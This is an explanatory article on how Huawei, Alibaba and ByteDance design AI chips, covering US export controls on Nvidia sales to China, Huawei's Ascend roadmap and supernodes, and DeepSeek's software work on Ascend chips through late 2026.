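# Chip design at Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, and the recruitment of Taiwanese and South Korean engineers

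## What was reported in February 2026, and how an AI chip is made

Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance are among China's largest technology companies. Huawei makes telecommunications equipment and smartphones, Alibaba runs online marketplaces and a large cloud computing business, and ByteDance owns TikTok. All three also design AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the large matrix multiplications in AI models. The American company Nvidia dominates the world market for these chips, and since 2022 the US government has restricted what Nvidia may sell to Chinese customers. A Chinese company that wants more computing power than the rules allow can rent it abroad or use Chinese-designed chips, which someone has to manufacture. The engineers with the most experience in chip manufacturing are largely in Taiwan and South Korea, at companies such as TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing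 Company), Samsung and SK Hynix, and Chinese chip makers have gone there to recruit.

### The New York Times article

On 14 February 2026 The New York Times published *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough*, by Meaghan Tobin. Tobin reported that China had spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry over a decade. Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance had started chip design businesses, and Chinese chip makers were building dozens of factories and had hired top engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. Even so, Tobin reported, catching up was getting harder.

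The $150 billion is probably too low. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* cites the newspaper's figure and warns that it could be a gross underestimate, because private and government-linked companies have also invested tens of billions of dollars. A large part of the sum came from one state fund, the third National IC Industry Investment Fund, which provided over 344 billion renminbi ($47.1 billion), according to Economics Observatory's *What's happening in China's semiconductor industry?* Such totals also depend on whether they count money promised, raised or spent, and few published figures make that clear.

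All three design businesses were several years old by 2026. Huawei founded its chip unit, HiSilicon, in 2004. Alibaba set up its own, T-Head, in 2018, and ByteDance was recruiting chip engineers by 2021. Three days before Tobin's article came out, the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES covered T-Head's launch of an AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E. On the day of the article, DIGITIMES put ByteDance's chip team at more than 1,000 employees. Huawei had been designing chips for over two decades and ByteDance for about five years, so there is no reason to expect the same results from both.

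The number of fabs in the reported "dozens of factories" is a poor guide to the number of AI chips, because a fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) can make anything from simple parts for washing machines to data-centre processors. The cost varies accordingly. The newest fabs can cost over $30 billion each, as the Washington think tank ITIF noted in *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024). At that price, $150 billion would pay for at most five, so most of the dozens must be cheaper plants for older kinds of chip, unless their owners found money elsewhere.

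Tobin attributed the hiring of Taiwanese and South Korean engineers to the chip makers, many of which work with Huawei. She did not report that Alibaba or ByteDance had hired them. Designing a chip and manufacturing one require different skills. An engineer who spent fifteen years raising output on a TSMC production line has much more to offer a Chinese manufacturer than a ByteDance team that writes circuit descriptions. The engineer's contribution is largely tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and has never been fully written down.

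Other observers agree that catching up will be slow. The analyst Tim Rühlig told the German broadcaster DW in April 2026 that China may need "a decade or so". *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, is more pessimistic. It projects that the computing power of Huawei's output will fall to about 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027. Huawei can improve every year and still fall behind if Nvidia improves faster and builds more chips.

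### From specification to server

A chip design house is a company or unit that designs chips and has others manufacture them, such as HiSilicon, T-Head or Nvidia. A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, such as TSMC, Samsung or China's largest, SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation). For example, Huawei designed the Kirin 9030 Pro, a smartphone processor, and SMIC made it. It was the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025 (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). The research company SemiAnalysis compared its performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

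**Specification and architecture.** Design begins with a specification, a document that sets out what the chip must do, how much power it may draw and what it may cost. Architects at the design house then decide how many multiplying units the chip needs, how much memory to place beside them, and how fast chips should pass data to one another. These choices depend largely on whether customers want the chip for training, which builds a model from data, or for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests.

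Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes *n*³ multiplications but involves only 3*n*² numbers, counting the result. With *n* at 4,096, that is about 69 billion multiplications on 50 million numbers, so the chip uses each number it fetches many times. Training consists largely of such work, so a training chip needs as many multiplying units as possible. When a model answers a single user, it produces text one piece at a time, and much of the work is multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers. That takes *n*² multiplications on slightly more than *n*² numbers, so the chip uses almost every number only once before it has to fetch another. Memory speed then limits the chip's speed, and many of the multiplying units sit idle. Operators can recover some of the reuse by serving many users in one batch, but an inference chip still depends heavily on its memory.

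**Circuit description.** Engineers at the design house next write the chip as code, in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The code specifies which data moves where at each tick of the chip's clock. Design houses rarely write all of it themselves. They license ready-made blocks from other companies, such as processor cores from the British company Arm or the circuits that move data to and from memory.

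**Verification.** Engineers test the design before manufacture because a chip company usually cannot correct an error once it is in the silicon. They run the design's code in simulation against millions of test cases, load it onto reprogrammable chips that imitate the finished product, and prove mathematically that some parts of the circuit meet their specification. On a large chip, this can take more people than the design itself. The design house does this work in-house, but the software for it comes mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which all carry out much of their chip software business in the United States.

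**Physical layout.** Software then translates the code into logic gates, and engineers place billions of transistors on the chip and route the wires between them. They check that signals arrive in time and that no part of the chip overheats. Some design houses do this themselves, and others pay a specialist such as Broadcom. The foundry supplies rules and electrical models for its own manufacturing process, so a layout drawn to TSMC's rules will not work at SMIC. A Chinese company that loses access to a foreign foundry can keep its architecture and most of its code, but it has to redo the layout and usually accept a larger or slower chip.

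**Tape-out** is when the design house sends a finished design to be manufactured for the first time. The foundry, or a specialist supplier, turns the design files into photomasks, the stencils through which light prints the circuit. A set for an advanced process costs millions of dollars, and the first samples, which may not work, come back months later. A company that announces a tape-out has finished a design but does not yet have a product.

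**Wafer manufacture.** The foundry prints the circuit in many layers onto a round silicon wafer, usually 300 millimetres across. This takes hundreds of steps and roughly three months. Foundries sell their processes by node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as 7 nm or 5 nm (nanometres, or billionths of a metre). These names no longer measure any part of the transistor, but a smaller number still means that more transistors fit in the same area. The printing is called lithography. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a much shorter wavelength than deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so they can print in one step features that DUV machines need several passes to produce. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China.

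**Testing.** A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Before cutting, the foundry or a testing company touches each die with fine probes to find out whether it works. The share that work is the yield. For AI chips, which are very large, yield can decide whether a product is worth making. In a simple model, the yield is *e*^(−*AD*), where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A wafer holds about 65 dies of 8 square centimetres each. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 45 percent, or about 29 working dies. With 0.3, it is 9 percent, or about six. These defect rates are illustrative, but they show how a foundry with somewhat worse cleanliness or process control can get a fifth as many working dies from the same number of wafers.

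Designers can reduce these losses by building in spare circuits, selling dies with some sections switched off, or splitting the chip into smaller dies. If the same foundry, at 0.3 defects, makes dies half as large, about 43 of the 143 on a wafer work, enough for 21 pairs instead of six whole chips. A finished AI chip may therefore hold several dies, and counts of "chips" and "dies" can differ by a factor of two or more.

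**Packaging.** The dies then go into one package with their memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor to feed it data fast enough. Three companies make most of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The processor and memory usually sit on a thin, densely wired slab of silicon, and it is difficult to assemble the package without damaging any part. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is the industry standard. Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* describes how Huawei, cut off from TSMC, turned to a Chinese packaging company, SJ Semiconductor. One executive told Nikkei Asia that HiSilicon had sent "an elite task force" there to help improve its packaging. Nikkei Asia considers SJ Semiconductor's service a viable alternative to TSMC's. In this case a chip designer was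 teaching a manufacturer, and the account mentions no foreign recruits.

**Servers and software.** Equipment makers mount the packaged chips on boards and build these into servers. Some also link many accelerators so closely that software can use them as one large machine, called a supernode. The hardware is useless without software that turns an AI model, normally written in a general framework such as PyTorch, into instructions for that particular chip. The design house has to write and maintain this software. Nvidia has done so since it introduced its CUDA platform in 2007, and programmers have written an enormous amount of code for it. A buyer who moves to a Chinese chip has to convert or rewrite part of that code, then find out why some of it runs slowly. Alibaba and ByteDance have an advantage over independent chip companies because they are their own customers and can fit the chip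 to models they already run.

The process typically takes two to three years from specification to server. A chip that reaches data centres in 2026 therefore reflects what its designers knew in 2023 or 2024, and which foundry they thought they could use. US rules have changed several times since then.

### US limits on selling AI chips to China

Export controls are government rules on who may receive which chips, tools, software and services. The US government put Huawei on a restricted list in 2019, which cut it off from American technology. The controls reached AI chips in general in late August 2022, when the Commerce Department notified Nvidia to stop selling the A100, then its most important chip, to Chinese customers. The Wire China (2023) reported that this put $400 million in quarterly sales at risk and that Nvidia's share price fell 6 percent.

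A general rule followed in October 2022. It restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links and nearly full computing power. A year later the Commerce Department closed that gap by dropping the test for links and relying on a measure it calls total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The main threshold was 4,800, with a further test for performance per unit of area. The A100 comes to about 5,000 and its successor, the H100, to about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, at under 2,400, to stay below the threshold.

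In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20 and a comparable chip from AMD, Nvidia's closest American competitor. It relented within months, but by then the Chinese government had begun to steer buyers toward domestic chips. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concludes that the hard line backfired, but says China's apparent willingness to do without American hardware may be a bluff. It also reports that Chinese buyers got around the controls through smuggled chips sold in Shenzhen, computing power rented in other countries, and stockpiles bought before the rules took effect. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly judges that over the whole period the controls disrupted China's access to leading chips but mainly sped up the adoption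 of Chinese products.

The largest relaxation came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. He said on social media that sales would be limited to select buyers and that the US government would take 25 percent, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). The H200 dates from 2024 and belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind its Blackwell chips, which Nvidia still could not sell to China. It was still well ahead of any Chinese chip. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) rated it some 30 percent more powerful than Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, and noted that Huawei did not expect to match it until late 2027.

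In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications for the H200 one by one. The 25 percent became a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they must enter the United States, where the duty is charged, before going on to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the games and messaging company Tencent, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

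On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August Reuters reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). By then the Chinese government was issuing import licences case by case. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

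In early November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, this would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of the 600,000 must have arrived after he spoke, in roughly the same quarter. Either Nvidia had yet to record most of those sales or the reported stock is too large. Kress added that Nvidia was no longer shipping such products to China, but according to AsiaOne she did not say why or whether the halt was permanent.

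The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, meanwhile, announced a rule in mid-November meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on shipments by renting computing power from data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 H200s, a small installation by current standards. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception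 for some American-owned customers. It also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and its successor never enforced.

The Chinese government wanted ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200s abroad, but the American government had now made it harder to use them there.

Congress may tighten limits on chip exports further. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, ABC News, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson then said there was a growing consensus for limits, and lawmakers pressed for at least four bills (*China's access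 to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, The Korea Times, 2026). One would give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips, and another would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November but left the dispute over AI chips unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Huang was due before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, two days after House committees had interviewed him (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Marketplace, 2026).

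That same day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The three bills would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, writing into law a ban that so far rests on administration policy. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December, the defence bill had not passed and Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case. A Chinese company could apply to buy the H200, but it needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments, and Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip.

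## Huawei's Ascend chips and the machines built from them

Huawei is China's largest domestic supplier of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Its design unit, HiSilicon, became known for the Kirin processors in Huawei's smartphones. The Kirin 990 phone processor and the Ascend 910 data-centre chip both contain versions of a processor core that Huawei calls Da Vinci. *DaVinci* (Zhan Xu of Huawei, 2020) lists three sizes of the core. The largest performs 8,192 operations per clock cycle, the one in the Kirin 990 performs 4,096, and the smallest performs 512. Huawei could therefore use one basic design in phones, cameras, cars and servers. It launched the Ascend 310, an 8-watt inference chip, in 2018 and the much larger 910, for training, in 2019.

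TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend chips. In May 2019 the US government began requiring American companies to get a licence to sell Huawei parts, software or support, including chip design programs from Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC could keep making chips for Huawei because the rule covered foreign-made goods only if they had enough American content. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign foundries make to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software, which every advanced foundry uses. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September.

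HiSilicon thus lost access to the process it had designed the 910 for, a version of TSMC's 7 nm node that uses EUV lithography. No Chinese foundry can offer this process. Later Ascend chips have used dies from SMIC, whose yields are lower than TSMC's, and dies that TSMC made for another customer but that ended up with Huawei.

### The Da Vinci core

Each Da Vinci core has three computing units. The scalar unit works on single numbers, the vector unit on rows of numbers, and the matrix unit, which Huawei calls the cube, on whole blocks. Huawei's *Abstract Hardware Architecture*, a guide for programmers, describes how they work together:

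1. The scalar unit reads the program, works out where the data are in memory and how often to repeat each loop, and places instructions in queues for the other units.
2. A data-movement unit copies a block of numbers from the chip's main memory into the core's small local memory.
3. The matrix unit multiplies blocks, or the vector unit performs simpler steps such as setting negative results to zero. Either writes its result back to local memory.
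4. The data-movement unit copies the result out to main memory.

While the matrix unit multiplies one block, the data-movement unit fetches the next. The scalar unit sends synchronisation instructions so that no unit starts before its data arrive.

Most of the speed comes from the matrix unit. In one clock cycle it multiplies two blocks of 16 rows and 16 columns, which takes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiplications, each followed by an addition. The two blocks hold 512 numbers, so each number is used 16 times. *DaVinci* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Huawei, compares such a core with a graphics-processor core that also has a matrix unit, scaling both to a 12 nm process. The Da Vinci core took up 13.2 square millimetres and delivered 8 trillion operations per second, against 5.2 square millimetres and 1.7 trillion for the graphics core. By Huawei's own figures, that is nearly twice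 the speed for the same area. The matrix unit is less flexible, however, because it can't do work other than matrix multiplication.

Keeping the matrix unit supplied with data is harder than building it. Liao and colleagues calculated that the 910's computing units take in about 2,048 terabytes per second at full speed, while its high-bandwidth memory delivers about one. To make up this 2,000-fold difference, each core has to keep blocks of data in local memory and reuse them many times before fetching more. It has 64 kilobytes for each of the two blocks it is multiplying, 256 kilobytes for results and a further megabyte behind those. The programmer or a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), rather than the hardware, decides when each block moves, and a single operation can have millions of valid orders. A poor choice leaves the matrix unit idle, which is why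 software matters so much on these chips.

The peak speed of the first Ascend 910 follows from a short multiplication:

32 cores × 4,096 multiply-adds × 2 operations × 1 billion ticks per second ≈ 262 trillion operations per second

The first two numbers are in Huawei's slides. The slides do not state the clock speed, but the analysis firm TechInsights puts it at 1.0 GHz. The product of the three numbers is 262,144 billion operations per second, slightly more than Huawei's published figure of 256 trillion, or 256 teraflops. The difference is probably because Huawei counted in steps of 1,024 instead of 1,000, as engineers often do, since 262,144 is 256 × 1,024. Elsewhere in the same slides, 2,048 chips of 256 teraflops add up to 512 petaflops (thousands of teraflops), which is correct only in steps of 1,024. These figures are theoretical maximums that assume every matrix unit is busy in every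 clock cycle.

The 910 drew up to 350 watts. Its package held a computing die, an input/output die, four stacks of memory and two blank pieces of silicon that kept the package mechanically balanced.

### From the 910 to the 960

Manufacturers quote chip speeds in different number formats. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four. INT8 also uses eight bits, but only for whole numbers. Shorter formats are faster and need less memory but are less precise, so a speed in FP8 cannot be compared directly with one in FP16.

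| Chip | Peak speed, teraflops | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | 256 (FP16) | 32 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 0.09 TB/s | 2019 |
| 910B | about 375 (FP16), best versions | up to 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s | about 2023 |
| 910C | about 750 (FP16) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s | early 2025 |
| 950PR | 1,000 (FP8), 2,000 (FP4) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s | early 2026 |
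| 950DT | 1,000 (FP8), 2,000 (FP4) | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s | late 2026 |
| 960 | 2,000 (FP8), 4,000 (FP4) | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | planned for 2027 |

Most of the figures for the 950 and 960 come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, which Eric Xu (2025) presented in September 2025 as Huawei's rotating chairman. The memory figures for the 950PR and 960 come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. All of these figures are Huawei's specifications, not measurements.

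The 910C contains two computing dies in one package, and the figures in the 910B row are roughly half of the 910C's. Sources differ on the 910C's speed. Eric Xu said a machine of 384 chips reaches up to 300 petaflops, or 781 teraflops per chip. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei and the company SiliconFlow, reports efficiencies that imply about 1,500 teraflops in INT8 and so about 750 in FP16. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on an attention routine for the same machine, implies 707. Clock speed may explain part of the gap. The chip has 48 matrix cores, and if each still does 4,096 multiply-adds per clock cycle, they reach 707 teraflops at 1.8 GHz and about 750 at 1.9 GHz.

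On these figures, the 950 is slower than its predecessor in 8-bit arithmetic, at 1,000 teraflops against about 1,500. The first figure is for FP8 and the second for INT8, but Zuo and colleagues wrote that INT8 makes the 910C about as efficient as FP8 hardware. Huawei improved the chip in other ways. The 950 handles FP8 and FP4 directly, so it can run models published in those formats without converting them. Its links are two and a half times as fast, and it can fetch data from memory in 128-byte pieces instead of 512-byte ones, which wastes less bandwidth when the data are scattered. Eric Xu said Huawei would generally double computing power with each yearly release, but for 8-bit work that doubling starts with the 960.

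The specifications also apply only to the best chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an article for the research company SemiAnalysis, Bryan Shan and Patel (2026) found Ascend 950 chips on offer with varying numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Only a fraction of the computing dies and memory stacks meet the target, so Huawei sorts both and pairs weaker dies with weaker memory. Shan and Patel write that Nvidia sorts only the computing dies. The 950PR they tested had 28 matrix cores and 56 vector cores.

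### Separate chips for prompts and answers

A language model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time (decode). Huawei built the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode. The two chips use the same computing die but different memory.

The table above shows why. At eight bits, each of the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, takes up one byte. Processing a token requires two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The 950PR can perform 625 operations in the time it needs to fetch one byte, so it has to use each parameter for about 310 tokens to stay busy. A long prompt easily supplies that many, because the chip processes its tokens together, but the chip generates each user's answer one token at a time. The 950DT's faster memory lowers the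 requirement to about 125 tokens, which means answering about 125 users at once in a batch. The key-value cache limits batching, however. It holds intermediate results for every earlier token of each conversation, and users can share those only if their prompts begin the same way.

A 950PR can therefore use slower, cheaper memory. Huawei developed its own memory for both chips, called HiBL and HiZQ. Eric Xu also recommended the 950PR for the systems that choose which products or videos to show a user, which likewise depend more on computing power than on memory speed. The 950DT is also the chip for training, which needs both fast memory and fast links.

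The split has drawbacks. The chip that processes a prompt must send the key-value cache across the network to the chip that generates the answer. Operators also have to guess how many of each chip to buy, and some will sit idle if users start sending longer prompts or asking for longer answers. The division is not strict, since DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose models are the best-known software for Ascend, has published speeds for both stages on the 950DT.

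### The new roadmap and the shortage

Huawei brought forward the launch of its Ascend 960 chips at its annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026. A year earlier it had promised the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. David Wang, by then the rotating chairman, announced the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT, the training chip, is now due three quarters earlier than planned and may follow the 950DT within months. The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

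Huawei has not brought forward the release of the machine built from the new chips nearly as much. 董's *华为全联接大会* (2026), in the Chinese financial press, reports that the air-cooled version will arrive in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled one in the fourth. Huawei now plans to link 4,096 chips in the machine, down from 15,488. The Russian trade publisher Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) gives the new version's speed as 8 exaflops (millions of teraflops) in FP8, compared with 30 in the original plan.

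Experts cited by the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 in *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026) blame the cut on bottlenecks in manufacturing capacity and high-bandwidth memory. Huawei has not confirmed that explanation, but its executive Eric Xu conceded that capacity was tight, that the company could hardly meet demand within China, and that it could not expand abroad in the short term. The analyst Jon Peddie also noted this admission in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) and warned that some of the announced numbers still lacked a datasheet.

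Ten weeks later, on 30 November, Huawei's cloud business did open an Ascend 950 service to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Renting out computing time takes fewer chips than selling machines, because several customers can share the same chips.

### How a supernode makes up for weaker chips

Huawei cannot get its chips made on the most advanced processes, so it decided to concentrate on what Eric Xu called "making breakthroughs by combining chips". The result is the supernode, which Huawei sells as the SuperPoD. An ordinary data centre can also connect thousands of accelerators, but the links between its servers are much slower than those inside each server. Engineers therefore try to keep the parts of a model that exchange the most data within one server, which typically has eight chips. A supernode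 extends the fast links across many cabinets.

This suits the way developers now build large models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its layers contain 256 "experts", or blocks of parameters, and the model sends each token to eight of them. A chip that holds several experts has to run them in turn, but if each expert has its own chip or die, they can all run at once, and each die reads only its own parameters from memory. However, tokens then have to travel to their experts and back at every such layer, which is practical only over fast links.

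Huawei's first supernode, the CloudMatrix 384, links 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 of Huawei's Kunpeng general-purpose processors. Zuo and colleagues report that moving data between servers, rather than within one, reduces bandwidth by less than 3 percent and adds less than a microsecond of delay. They ran DeepSeek-R1 across 320 dies, with one expert on each. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second, with no user waiting more than 50 milliseconds for the next token. When they cut the maximum wait to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second because each chip could serve fewer users at once. DeepSeek had reported 1,850 tokens per second for each Nvidia H800. Huawei tested its own product and the two setups differed, so the results do not establish a lead over the H800, though they do show that chips with weaker individual specifications can perform competitively in a well-connected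 machine.

The successor, the Atlas 950, is designed for up to 8,192 of the 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, delivering 8 exaflops in FP8. The machine Huawei displayed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026), and Huawei's cloud service offers the same size. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) says this version delivers 1 exaflop in FP8 and has 256 terabytes of memory that every chip can address. The chips' own high-bandwidth memory totals only about 147 terabytes, so the 256 terabytes must include slower memory attached to the general-purpose processors.

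Huawei had deployed more than 300 of the 384-chip machines by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). 董 attributes the figure of 1,000 to the 950 machine instead, but this is unlikely because that machine had only just entered commercial use.

### What a supernode costs

Each of the 48 servers in a CloudMatrix 384 contains seven switch chips, which direct data between processors. Another 112 switch chips in separate racks connect the servers. The machine therefore has 448 switch chips for its 384 accelerators, and 5,376 links connect the two levels of switches. Four of its 16 racks hold only communication equipment. Larger machines also need optical cables, because copper cables can span at most two racks.

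A machine with more and weaker chips uses more electricity for the same work, and some of it goes to chips that are waiting. A readout published by Shan and Patel shows a 950PR drawing 203 watts with no program running. At that rate, 8,192 idle chips would draw about 1.7 megawatts. The links also need power. For the 960 machine, Huawei developed optical units that sit beside the chips, called near-packaged optics. It says that 5,500 of them replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. That is at least 134 watts for each of the machine's 4,096 chips, so conventional optics would have used a large share of the machine's electricity.

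ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reports an average of 300 hours between hardware failures for 1,000 chips. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, an 8,192-chip machine would have one about every 37 hours. In a 40-day training run, 1,024 chips would have about three failures and 8,192 about 26. After each failure, the operator has to replace or bypass the faulty part and resume from the last saved copy of the model, losing any work done since then. Huawei says its cloud service can restore operations within ten minutes and sustain training for 40 days. It also claims 99.8 percent availability for the 960 machine, which would mean about 17 hours of downtime a year.

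Much of the supernode draws on Huawei engineers' three decades of experience with telecommunications networks. A company that designs only accelerators would find the supernode harder to copy than the chip.

### CANN and the work on DeepSeek's models

Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA is CANN, short for Compute Architecture for Neural Networks. Its lowest layer is a driver that lets the operating system control the chip. Above it, a runtime manages memory and starts each computation, and libraries supply ready-made routines for common operations. The graph engine optimizes whole models written in a framework such as PyTorch, for example by merging two steps so that the result of the first never has to leave local memory. Programmers who need a routine that the libraries lack can write it in a language called Ascend C.

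Huawei's own account of early 2025 suggests that moving existing models to Ascend is harder than the "almost friction-free" process Zuo and colleagues describe. After DeepSeek-R1 came out that January, Huawei's teams worked until the end of April to bring the inference performance of the 910B and 910C up to what customers needed, and customers made many complaints. Huawei responded in August by promising to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of the year. For the compiler and the virtual instruction set it promised only open interfaces, so outsiders can build on those parts but cannot see how they work. Huawei says it intends to make its money on hardware, which free software helps to sell.

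When DeepSeek released its V4 models in 2026, Huawei documented Ascend support from the first day, SemiAnalysis noted. Outside projects followed with their own documentation. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, the SGLang project, which makes a widely used open-source program for running models, explains how to run the smaller V4 model on Ascend. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, from the software company Alauda, describes a test in which the same model, with 280 gigabytes of parameters, ran on 16 older 910B chips.

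DeepSeek then began to write low-level Ascend software itself. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its libraries, including those for multiplying matrices, sending tokens to experts, and attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones to decide which matter. Shan and Patel describe the relationship as a trade between Huawei, which has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips, and DeepSeek, which cannot buy the computing power it needs. DeepSeek's engineers may also be able to help with chip design. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said on a podcast that Jensen Huang had once visited DeepSeek with technical questions and that its engineers suggested changes to Nvidia's chip design, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026).

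The most widely quoted result is for FlashMLA, DeepSeek's library of attention routines. After an update in late November, it reached 425 teraflops on the Ascend 950 when processing prompts, or 98.5 percent of the hardware's peak, according to the financial site 东方财富网's *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026). The September figure was 410 teraflops. When generating answers, FlashMLA reached 372 teraflops, or 86.1 percent of peak. Generation is harder because the model stores its key-value cache in a compressed 8-bit or 4-bit format. The chip must expand the numbers to 16 bits before the matrix unit can use them, and it cannot always do so fast enough.

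Using 98.5 percent of the Ascend 950's capacity is impressive programming, but it doesn't show how fast the chip is. The figures imply a 16-bit peak of about 431 teraflops, well below the 910C's. The routine in *AMLA* used only 86.8 percent of a 910C's capacity and still ran at 614 teraflops. In 2025, DeepSeek reported up to 640 teraflops for a similar routine on Nvidia chips, so the Ascend 950 reaches about two-thirds of that speed even when almost fully used.

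Attention is also only one part of a model. If it takes 30 percent of the time needed to process a prompt, the improvement from 410 to 425 teraflops shortens the whole job by about 1 percent. The percentage excludes power, price and the time that chips spend waiting for one another.

TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for users on Ascend chips. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives DeepSeek's measurements from actual service on the 950DT. Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, half of the users waited no more than 277 milliseconds for the first token of the answer, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

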